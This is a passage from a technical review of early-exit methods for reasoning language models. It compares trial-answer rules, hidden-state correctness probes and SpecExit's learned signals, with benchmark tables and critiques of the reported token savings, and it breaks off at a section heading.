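In code, a short trial answer may contain only boilerplate, which a model can write confidently whether or not it has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues normally let the model write 20 tokens of the trial answer. In a LiveCodeBench example, the first 20 tokens of both solutions were imports and function declarations, and the scores began to vary only later.

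Averaging over a longer answer also hides uncertainty. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.40 and all the others 0.99. With the geometric mean, the confidence in a two-token answer is 0.63, far below DEER's threshold of 0.95. In a 20-token answer, the same uncertain token leaves the confidence at just under 0.95.

For code, Nguyen and colleagues allowed 100 tokens per trial answer instead of 20 and multiplied the thresholds by 0.99, which would lower 0.95 to about 0.94. They also left Dynasor, answer convergence and PUMA (the rule by Min and colleagues) out of the main comparison on code, because these rules need a complete answer at each checkpoint and a complete program can take thousands of tokens. Agreement is also hard to define for programs, since two correct ones can look quite different.

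Still, trial answers can work for short functions with some models, so SpecExit's statement that answer prompts fail in coding is too strong. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tested DEER on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DEER cut token use by 33% and raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.3%. With Qwen3-4B, it cut token use by 20% but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 86.6%.

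Multiple-choice questions have the opposite problem, because the model can give a complete trial answer, a single letter, before any reasoning. Datta and colleagues found that this letter often never changes. When it doesn't, a rule based on agreement would stop as soon as it had collected enough answers, whether or not the reasoning supported them. Multiple-choice answers are also more likely than free-form answers to agree by chance.

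The answer format alone doesn't determine how well a rule works. AQuA and MMLU-Pro are both multiple-choice, but the learned rule of Dong and colleagues saved 29.1% of tokens on AQuA's mathematics problems, compared with 18.7% for a static budget, while the static budget did better on MMLU-Pro with all four models. The subject alone doesn't determine it either, because for three of those models the static budget also did better on the subset of MMLU-Pro questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering.

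### The cost of asking

A trial answer takes few tokens if the model stops right after giving it. To get one, Dong and colleagues append the end-of-thinking marker and "Final answer:", then cut off the reply at the first line break. The replies average 4.3 to 11.0 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. With up to 14 checkpoints per trace, these replies add 0.8–7.2% to the reasoning tokens.

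Without that cut-off, some models go on to explain their answer. With the same prompt on GSM8K, the average reply grows from 6.0 tokens to 37.6 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 4.7 to 8.4 for Qwen3-32B.

Which rule saves more tokens can depend on the length of the trial answers. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the learned rule saved 45.7% of tokens and the static budget saved 34.1% when trial answers were counted only up to the line break. When every trial answer was counted as the maximum 48 tokens, the learned rule saved 23.8% and the static budget saved 33.1%. But cutting at the line break works only for answers that fit on one line, and would cut most programs off after their first import statement.

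SpecExit also criticizes answer prompts for the time they take. Yang and colleagues measured both tokens and time for DEER in the same paper. The table shows how both changed relative to full reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: time | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: tokens | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −32% | +48% | −30% | −23% |
| MATH-500 | −27% | −2% | −49% | +14% |
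| AIME | −9% | −10% | −30% | −11% |
| HumanEval+ | −20% | +38% | −33% | −40% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0% | +55% | −4% | −9% |
| ARC-Challenge | −44% | +28% | −46% | −15% |

DEER was slower than full reasoning in five of the 12 cases. The slowdowns on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, which SpecExit cites against answer prompts, occurred with Qwen3-4B; DEER was faster on both with the Llama model. The delay caused by the interruptions is clearest on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-4B, where the output was no shorter but took 55% longer.

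Xiang and colleagues also found DEER slower than full reasoning. DEER took 4.2 seconds instead of 3.1 on MATH-500, and 15.6 seconds instead of 8.3 on a set of AMC competition problems. But according to Dong and colleagues, DEER's designers reported 27.9–40.1% less time on the same two benchmarks.

How much time trial answers add depends largely on how the software handles interruptions. As a model generates text, the software normally caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens. If a trial answer can start from that cache, the model doesn't have to process the trace again. Dong and colleagues ran their learned rule this way with Qwen3-8B, on a server handling 16 requests at a time. On MATH-500, the rule interrupted the model nearly ten times per question, but the time per generated token stayed within 2% of the figure for full reasoning, and the rule finished in 80% of the time full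 reasoning took. Even with the cache turned off, the time per token rose by only 4% on MATH-500 and 2% on MMLU-Pro.

So reprocessing the trace is unlikely to explain the slow results for DEER. The number of interruptions may matter more, since DEER interrupts at every "Wait", while the learned rule interrupts at no more than 14 fixed points. DEER's designers expected a delay and proposed generating the trial answer in parallel with further reasoning. An implementation without parallel generation could be much slower even if it generates the same number of tokens.

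The bill can also rise when the response time doesn't. Some services charge for text that the user sends again, which includes the trace so far at each trial answer and each time reasoning resumes. In the earlier question about Darrell's and Allen's ages, full reasoning and its answer took 1,065 tokens. A rule that asks at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and then stops generates 796, but it also sends 3,328 tokens again, not counting the question itself. If each of those costs p times as much as a generated token, the total is

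796 + 3,328p.

At p = 0.025, a typical price when the service has cached the text, the total is 879. At p = 0.25, typical without caching, it is 1,628, well above the total for full reasoning. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, the learned rule lost its advantage over a static budget at values of p between 0.026 and 0.079. Asking for trial answers less frequently helps preserve that advantage. With four checkpoints instead of 14, the value of p at which the rule lost its advantage for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K rose from 0.079 to 0.34.

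### Are internal signals better?

The drawbacks of trial answers matter less if they provide a better signal. In one comparison using Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that their learned rule saved more tokens than a simple probe on both MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

Tan and colleagues compared signals in a harder setting, which they call zero-step thinking. Before any reasoning takes place, the software has to decide whether the model should reason at all. It gives the model either an empty reasoning trace or a stock sentence that marks the thinking as finished, and computes a signal from that. They concluded that methods based on "internal states" generally work better than "prompt-based" ones.

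The labels "internal" and "prompt-based" don't separate methods that read hidden states from methods that ask for a trial answer. The internal group includes a probe on hidden states, but also DEER and a rule based on the entropy of a trial answer, which both need an answer prompt. The prompt-based group includes Dynasor and several methods that ask the model for a verdict or a confidence rating in words.

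The difference was large on GPQA-Diamond with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Method | Group | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating in words | Prompt-based | 51.5% | −18.2 |
| Dynasor | Prompt-based | 43.4% | −16.2 |
| Probe on hidden states | Internal | 3.0% | −0.5 |
| DEER | Internal | 2.1% | −0.5 |
| Entropy of a trial answer | Internal | 20.8% | +0.5 |

But part of the difference may come from tuning, which favoured the internal methods. Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for those three methods by hand after seeing the results, whereas they had to use the highest possible score as the threshold for the rating and Dynasor.

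No method was best throughout by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe, which unlike DEER needs no trial answer, had the highest AUC on AIME 2025 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 0.72, but not with the 7-billion-parameter model or on other benchmarks. With the larger model, the probe was better calibrated than DEER in mathematics but worse calibrated in science. Its calibration error was 0.13 on MATH-500, compared with 0.19 for DEER, and 0.53 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.35 for DEER.

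## What hidden states reveal about whether an answer is right

The argument for using hidden states also assumes that they encode whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. Zhang and colleagues tested this for the target "correct now" by training probes to predict whether the answer the model has just written is right. They trained separate probes for six reasoning models and four sets of problems, three in mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and one in logic (KnowLogic).

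### A probe for intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues cut each trace into chunks at words such as "wait". Each chunk contained an intermediate answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled right or wrong by comparing it with the correct answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on 1,000 MATH training problems gave 6,259 chunks, about six per problem.

In its two-layer form, the probe takes the hidden state e at the end of a chunk and computes

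p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle layer has 16 or 32 units. Without that layer, the formula reduces to a linear probe. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers tried 216 settings, took the ten with the highest accuracy on held-back data and kept the smallest probe among them. In 15 of 24 cases, that probe was linear.

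When most intermediate answers are correct, a probe can do well in training by predicting "correct" every time. To counter this, the training loss weights the two classes differently:

L = −(1/N) Σ [wα yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Here yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, w is the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the training data, and α is one of the settings tuned by the search. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 77% of the training answers were correct, so w was about 0.3. The search gave α = 2, so a correct answer counted about 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

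### Mathematics and logic

The table shows how well the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B did on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. Precision is the share of answers the probe classified as correct that really were correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the probe classified as correct.

| Dataset | AUC | ECE | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 77% | 85% | 82% |
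| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85% | 37% | 38% |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 | 62% | 62% | 41% |

The signal is weaker in logic, where the probe missed more than half of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because mathematics plays a larger part in the training of reasoning models. The probe did better with larger models, and its precision on KnowLogic was 80% with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

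Accuracy is misleading on AIME, where it is highest. The precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the AIME answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been about 88% accurate. A rule that stopped whenever this probe predicted "correct" would have stopped on wrong answers more often than on right ones.

Low calibration error can also be misleading. On GSM8K with QwQ-32B, the probe had an expected calibration error of only 0.03, but it classified nearly every answer as correct, including almost all of the wrong ones.

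Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the signal comes from training on long reasoning. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model that writes short solutions, and treated each response as one chunk. This probe did much worse than the one for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even when they tested the R1-Distill probe only on final answers. But the Instruct probe also had less training data, since a short solution gives one example per problem instead of about six.

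Other results show that the signal isn't specific to reasoning models. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on complete solutions to MATH-500 problems. On new problems, the probes' AUC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model, and 0.85 for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### Before the answer appears

To find out how early the signal appears, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states at the ends of paragraphs within each chunk, using the correctness of the next intermediate answer as the label. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy rose steeply over the first 10% of the chunk, changed little until the last 10%, and then rose again to 79%. Accuracy was 14 points below this final level at the 10% mark and 10 points below it at the halfway point.

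The main probe's results imply that about 70% of the test answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been more accurate than the probe at the 10% mark and roughly as accurate halfway through. The weighted loss partly explains this, because it gives up some accuracy to catch more wrong answers. Still, the early predictions would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used a different label, whether the final answer would be correct, and found a signal even earlier. David ran Qwen3-8B once on each of 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. A linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined trace length with the model's uncertainty about its next token, reached only 0.59, at eight tokens.

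Four tokens are too few to contain any real work on the problem, so the probe must be detecting something else, and the problem's difficulty is an obvious candidate. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A score based only on whether a problem was in the easy or hard group would have an AUC of 0.77. The probe had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.72 within the two groups, but difficulty also varies within each group.

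David stopped generation at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. Some answers may therefore have been labelled wrong only because the model needed more tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted the length of the solution.

### From a prediction to a stopping rule

Zhang and colleagues tested their probe as a stopping rule on MATH-500. It saved about 24% of tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but the model could write at most 10,000 tokens per problem. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) criticize this limit in *ChainSearch*. When they ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its traces exceeded 10,000 tokens. The limit probably matters less on MATH-500, where traces are shorter, but Zhang and colleagues' result may not hold for problems that need long reasoning.

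A probe may also do little or no better than a much simpler rule. Dong and colleagues compared a linear probe with a static budget on Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, the probe saved 14.1% of tokens and the static budget saved 13.7%. On MMLU-Pro, the probe saved 18.9% and the static budget saved 31.1%.

### Decoding the answer itself

*Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to predict which multiple-choice option the model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct. This is the "same as full reasoning" target. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and a revised version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

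The researchers compared the probe with trial answers and with a second language model that predicted the final answer from the unfinished trace. On the easier MMLU questions, the probe and the trial answers often identified the final choice from the start, well before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. The written reasoning was therefore often unnecessary on MMLU, but on GPQA-Diamond it reflected real progress towards an answer.

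The possible savings differed accordingly. The researchers stopped the model when the probe gave one option a probability of at least 95%, and used that option as the answer.

| Result | Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved | DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% | 33.4% |
| Tokens saved | gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy relative to full reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 100.8% |
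| Accuracy relative to full reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 98.2% |

These results required a probe that combines the hidden states of all tokens so far. The best such probe identified the final choice on MMLU 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. Linear probes that read a single token reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues' probe also read one token, but always at the end of a chunk that contained an answer. A single token may carry much less information elsewhere in the trace. Probing for the final choice also requires a fixed set of options, so it can't supply the answer to a free-form mathematics problem.

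A probe that seems to detect the model's decision might instead be detecting the next few words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and named several candidate answers. They took the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate. From that state, one probe correctly identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

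Han and colleagues got a different result in a setting closer to Goodfire's. Using Qwen3-8B on MMLU and a probe that combined all earlier reasoning tokens, they could read the final answer much more reliably than the next candidate answer. Upcoming words are therefore unlikely to explain all of Goodfire's results. But the model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which changed the result.

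### Difficulty can look like correctness

The main objection to correctness probes is that they may detect how hard the question is instead of whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model writes ten intermediate answers to an easy question and ten to a hard one. A probe that detects only difficulty would give all ten answers to the same question the same score.

| Question | Answer 1 | Answers 2–9 | Answer 10 | Probe's score |
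|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Wrong | Correct | Correct | 0.9 throughout |
| Hard | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | 0.1 throughout |

The ten correct and ten wrong answers form 100 correct-wrong pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the same score in 18 and the lower score in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.90. The probe is also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers scored 0.9 and 10% of those scored 0.1 are correct.

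Yet this probe is useless for choosing a stopping point. With a threshold of 0.85, the rule stops at the first answer to the easy question, which is the only wrong one, and never stops on the hard question. It therefore gets only one question right, while full reasoning gets both.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how the overall AUC conceals this:

AUC = λ × AUC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUC between questions,

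where λ is the share of correct-wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUC within questions is 0.5 and the AUC between questions is 0.988, which gives 0.90 overall.

Real test sets have many more questions, so λ is much smaller. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), an average of 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. One measure of the model's certainty about its tokens had an AUC of 0.799 overall, but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

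Zhang and colleagues don't rule out this explanation, because they report AUC over all questions together. Their stopping test has the same weakness. A rule that stopped early on easy questions and let the model finish hard ones could beat a rule that always stopped after the same number of answers, even if it used no information about individual answers.

The objection applies less directly to Goodfire's probes, because they predict which option the model will choose, and knowing that a question is easy isn't enough to predict whether that will be B or C. Difficulty could still affect how confident the probe is, and therefore when the rule stops the model's thinking.

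### Comparing attempts at the same question

A better test compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, so difficulty is the same for both. Bulut reconstructed David's experiment using 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe had an overall AUC of 0.849, almost the same as David's. Bulut then calculated the AUC separately for each of the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts. The average was 0.496, no better than guessing, and it stayed close to 0.5 at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

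A score based only on how often the model solved the problem in its other attempts had an overall AUC of 0.981 on the same data. Probes trained to find differences within problems did only slightly better than the original probe, with an average AUC of at most 0.556. The early signal was strong in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the successful ones, which suggests that the model had answered without much reasoning in the failed attempts.

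Bulut's results cover only the early part of the trace. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, tested hidden states from throughout the reasoning. They sampled 32 attempts per question from four models and trained probes to predict whether each attempt would end in a correct answer. In the table, the first number is the AUC across questions and the second is the AUC within questions. The last column covers logic puzzles about the order of three objects.

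| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.51 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

Among answers to the same question, the signal almost disappeared on MATH-500 and the logic puzzles. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the main model in Zhang and colleagues' study, it remained only on GSM8K. Across different questions on MATH-500, this model's hidden states also predicted correctness no better than those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is further reason to doubt that the signal comes from training on long reasoning.

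Zhang and colleagues' probe read the state just after an intermediate answer and predicted whether that answer was right, which should be easier than predicting the final outcome from an arbitrary step. These results therefore don't directly refute theirs. Bulut predicts that testing within questions would substantially reduce their results too, but didn't test this. How a probe is trained also matters. Another probe, which He and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, taken at similar stages of the reasoning, ranked attempts better.

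Other studies found that hidden states carry at least some information about which attempts at the same question are correct. Yuan and colleagues found that incorrect attempts by four non-reasoning models received higher error scores, on average, than correct attempts at the same problem. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correct attempts received the higher average scores, but only 14 problems had both kinds of attempt, so the result is inconclusive.

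The signal had little practical use even for the non-reasoning models. When Qwen2.5-3B attempted each problem 12 times, choosing the attempt with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice.

The clearest positive result comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), which studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin used a probe to score the model's answers to logic questions from its hidden states over the first 48 tokens, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. Across 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time.

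But a simple classifier that read only the text preferred the correct answer in 75% of the pairs. The model also reached its wrong answer sooner than its right one in most pairs, and the probe did well mainly on those, so it may have been detecting how soon the model answered rather than whether the answer was right. On GSM8K, the probe preferred the correct answer in only 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

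The text of a reasoning trace can carry much of the same information as the hidden states about whether an answer is right. *ReasonOps* (2026) reports an average within-problem AUC of about 0.70 for a classifier that uses only the kinds of reasoning moves in the trace. When the model read its own trace and judged whether it was correct, the AUC was 0.512.

### Comparing points in the same trace

A stopping rule requires another comparison, between earlier and later points in a single attempt. A probe could rank two attempts correctly and still give the same score throughout each. Zhang and colleagues' traces contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, so their data could be used to test this within traces, but they don't report such a test.

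In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took incorrect traces by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems and repeatedly resumed the reasoning from different points. This showed whether the model could still reach the correct answer from each point, and at which step it no longer could.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted a lower probability of success at that step than at similarly placed steps in the same trace. The probe therefore detected something about how the reasoning was going, beyond the difficulty of the question. The smaller model, with far fewer traces, showed no such difference.

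The effect was too weak to locate the step reliably. No single probe located it better than a rule that used only the length of the trace. For Qwen3-8B, the probe also gave at least a 50% chance of success at the end of 81% of the traces that a single step had ruined. Across questions, its AUC for predicting a correct answer was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used 11 text features.

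### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's own decisions. A stopping rule can still use that information, because the software acts on the probe's output. But whether the model itself uses the information matters for the stronger claim that models "know" when they are right. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats probe results by themselves as evidence of when information appears, and looks to interventions for evidence of its role in reasoning.

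One such intervention is steering, which changes hidden states along a chosen direction while the model generates text. If the model relied on the direction that a correctness probe reads, pushing its states towards "correct" might improve its answers. Yuan and colleagues found that steering raised accuracy by at most three points with Qwen2.5-3B and four with Qwen2.5-7B, and that the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points.

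Nwadike and colleagues ran a more systematic search on a 3-million-parameter model that they trained to solve arithmetic puzzles by trying operations and backtracking. By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. Steering changed some answers but produced no consistent improvement. In one of the better cases, it corrected five of 256 answers and made four correct ones wrong.

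When steering fails, the model may still be using the information in a way that a single direction can't capture. The choice of direction may also matter. He et al. report that steering along the directions they learned within questions did change the outcomes of reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced hidden states in new attempts with states from correct attempts, a technique called patching. When they blended the two equally, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but an intervention that makes the model incoherent is weak evidence about whether it normally uses that signal.

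One researcher traced what leads Qwen3-1.7B to write its end-of-thinking marker on GSM8K problems. Most of the marker's score came from a few feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens separately) near the end of the network. The researcher calls these blocks the termination circuit. The score stayed low even after trial answers had become correct and stable, then jumped when the model wrote a sentence stating its final answer.

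To see what triggers this jump, the researcher inserted sentences into the middle of traces and checked whether the end-of-thinking marker became the most likely next token.

| Inserted sentence | Traces in which the marker became most likely |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct final answer, after trial answers had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence, before they had settled | 16% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
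| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A sentence that states no answer | 0% |

Disabling four of the blocks at sentence boundaries left the model unable to stop, though its text stayed coherent. Patching the complete state from the real stopping point into an earlier boundary made the model stop there about 99% of the time. No single direction could make the model stop from an ordinary point in the trace, and the best one had only about 20% of patching's effect.

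These interventions show that the blocks are necessary for stopping, and that stating an answer triggers stopping only under certain conditions. They also help explain overthinking, since the model can be ready to answer correctly long before it writes the sentence that makes it stop. A rule based on its hidden states could therefore stop it sooner.

The experiments don't establish the researcher's stronger interpretation, that the circuit checks the stated answer against one the model has already computed internally. Once trial answers have settled, the trace may already contain the correct number, and the circuit could be matching the new sentence to that earlier text. Distinguishing the two explanations would require traces in which the model can already give the right answer but hasn't yet written it down.

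## Reading progress and the arrival of an answer

A probe that predicts correctness can score well just by detecting how hard the question is. Progress towards the answer and the answer's first arrival are closer to what a stopping rule needs. Detecting first arrival requires information only about text the model has already written, but measuring progress also requires a forecast of how much remains. If a model is 25% of the way to its answer, its hidden states would have to indicate how long the other 75% will be.

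### Position in the trace

Early work measured progress more simply, as how far the model was through its trace. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) read this position from the hidden states and displayed it as a progress bar. They also altered the encoding of this position while the model was reasoning, which they call overclocking, and report that in some cases the model then gave the same correct answer with up to six times fewer tokens. This is better evidence that the model uses the encoded information than the steering experiments with correctness probes, which mostly failed to improve answers.

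Position in a reasoning trace is measured against the trace's full length, including any unnecessary reasoning. One model may reach its answer a third of the way through and spend the rest of the trace checking it, while another does so 90% of the way through. Even a perfect estimate of position wouldn't show where to stop either model.

A model's position in its reasoning trace is also hard to predict precisely. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to estimate their own progress from 0 to 100% as they reason. FeedBagel's *Researchers Develop Method to Predict Real-Time Progress in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a best average error of 0.161 on mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 0.25 if the test points were spread evenly over the trace. Some error is unavoidable because repeated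 sampling from the same unfinished trace can produce continuations of different lengths.

### How SpecExit learns its signals

SpecExit, which Yang and colleagues developed at Tencent, measures how close a model's reasoning is to being sufficient. It builds on speculative decoding, a common method for speeding up a language model without, in principle, changing its output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in a single pass instead of generating them one by one. The target model keeps those before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself.

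The draft model computes a hidden state h, which a linear layer normally converts into scores for the next token. SpecExit adds three outputs to that layer:

Wh = [W_tok h, W_conf h, W_prog h, W_rem h].

The first part of the draft model's output contains the usual token scores. The other parts predict confidence, progress and the number of reasoning tokens still needed. Since the draft model runs anyway, producing these three numbers takes almost no extra computation.

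To make the training labels, Yang and colleagues took complete responses from the target model and inserted the end-of-thinking marker after each paragraph in turn. They found the earliest paragraph after which the model still gave its original answer and discarded the later reasoning. The progress label rises from 0 to 1 over the reasoning they kept. The confidence label is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

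These labels measure agreement with the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Because the training data leaves out surplus reasoning, the signals are not trained on the text that follows a missed stopping point.

Training minimises three squared errors alongside the usual loss for predicting tokens:

- **Confidence:** (σ(ĉ) − c)²
- **Progress:** (σ(p̂) − p)²
- **Remaining length:** (r̂ − log(1 + r))²

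Here ĉ, p̂ and r̂ are the raw outputs, and c, p and r are the labels. The logarithm makes an error of 100 tokens matter more when fewer tokens remain. Predicting 200 tokens when 100 remain gives a loss of 0.47, while predicting 5,100 when 5,000 remain gives 0.0004. The paper describes a weighting scheme that favours losses with small gradients, but the printed formula gives more weight to losses with large gradients.

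### When SpecExit stops

The raw signals fluctuate, so SpecExit smooths them with a running average:

xₜ = 0.1sₜ + 0.9xₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the new signal and xₜ the smoothed value. If a signal jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value after n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 0.794 after 15 steps and 0.815 after 16, so the signal needs 16 steps to pass a threshold of 0.8. A peak that lasts only one step raises the smoothed value by no more than 0.1. One step of speculative decoding can add several tokens, but the delay is still short compared with a trace of thousands.

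At the end of each paragraph, the software checks whether confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3 and remaining length is below 200 tokens. If all three are true, it drops any proposed tokens after the paragraph break and inserts the end-of-thinking marker.

Yang and colleagues also tested each signal alone, with stricter thresholds of 0.9 for confidence, 0.8 for progress and 100 tokens for remaining length. Confidence saved the most tokens, but both confidence and remaining length caused the model to stop too early on hard problems. Progress rose quickly at first, then fluctuated as the model reconsidered its work, so it often failed to trigger a useful exit.

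The example traces show why the forecasts fail. On a hard problem, the model begins by summarising the question, and during the summary the predicted confidence is high and the predicted remaining length is short. The predicted length rises sharply only when the detailed analysis begins. The hidden states therefore seem to reflect how the current passage is going more reliably than how much work remains.

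Removing smoothing lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME, HumanEval+ and GPQA-Diamond from 86.3% to 80.4%, and its average token use from 8,469 to 7,074. The paper's text wrongly states that removing smoothing increases token use. More than two thirds of the drop in average accuracy comes from AIME, where the model answered five fewer of the 30 questions correctly. On HumanEval+, the rule without smoothing was more accurate and used a third fewer tokens.

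### What SpecExit saved

The table compares full reasoning with SpecExit on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The savings are calculated from the token counts.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 95.3% → 93.8% | 1,414 → 649 | 54% |
| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 76.4% → 75.3% | 1,008 → 333 | 67% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 96.6% → 96.8% | 6,719 → 4,777 | 29% |
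| MATH-500 | Llama-8B | 81.8% → 80.6% | 6,878 → 1,968 | 71% |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B | 86.7% → 90.0% | 19,577 → 17,769 | 9% |
| AIME | Llama-8B | 36.7% → 36.7% | 22,170 → 8,160 | 63% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-4B | 90.9% → 89.6% | 5,079 → 4,319 | 15% |
| HumanEval+ | Llama-8B | 74.4% → 81.7% | 6,287 → 3,105 | 51% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-4B | 68.7% → 68.7% | 9,041 → 7,011 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Llama-8B | 43.6% → 46.0% | 8,857 → 6,849 | 23% |
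| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | 95.6% → 94.5% | 1,812 → 588 | 68% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-8B | 49.9% → 50.3% | 1,917 → 500 | 74% |

The paper's abstract reports an average reduction of 66%. That is about right for the Llama model in mathematics, but the average over all six benchmarks is 58% for that model and 33% for Qwen3-4B. The 66% matches the Llama model's result on GSM8K when the baseline is EAGLE3, a speculative decoding method without early stopping. For Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, the text reports a reduction of 53%, but the token counts in the table give 68%.

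On GPQA-Diamond, SpecExit saved 22–23% with both models without reducing accuracy. DEER saved at most 4% in the same experiments, so on graduate science the internal signals did better than confidence in a trial answer. The large savings on ARC-Challenge are less impressive because its grade-school questions may need little reasoning.

Qwen3-4B's small savings on AIME may have a different cause. When the researchers made this model skip its reasoning trace, it wrote about as many tokens as before, which suggests that it moved its reasoning into the response. An early exit can't save many tokens if the model continues reasoning in its response.

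The EAGLE3 results help show how noisy the accuracy figures are. Speculative decoding shouldn't affect accuracy, but with EAGLE3, Qwen3-4B dropped from 86.7% to 80.0% on AIME and the Llama model rose from 49.9% to 59.2% on ARC-Challenge. Most of SpecExit's changes in accuracy are smaller than these. The Llama model also scored only 12.6% on ARC-Challenge without thinking, about half the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the scoring probably missed many of its answers.

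SpecExit's speed relative to EAGLE3 varied as much as its token savings. It was 2.9 times as fast on HumanEval+ with the Llama model, but 10% slower on AIME with Qwen3-4B. Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with a static budget, so part of the savings might be possible without reading hidden states.

### Finding where the answer first appears

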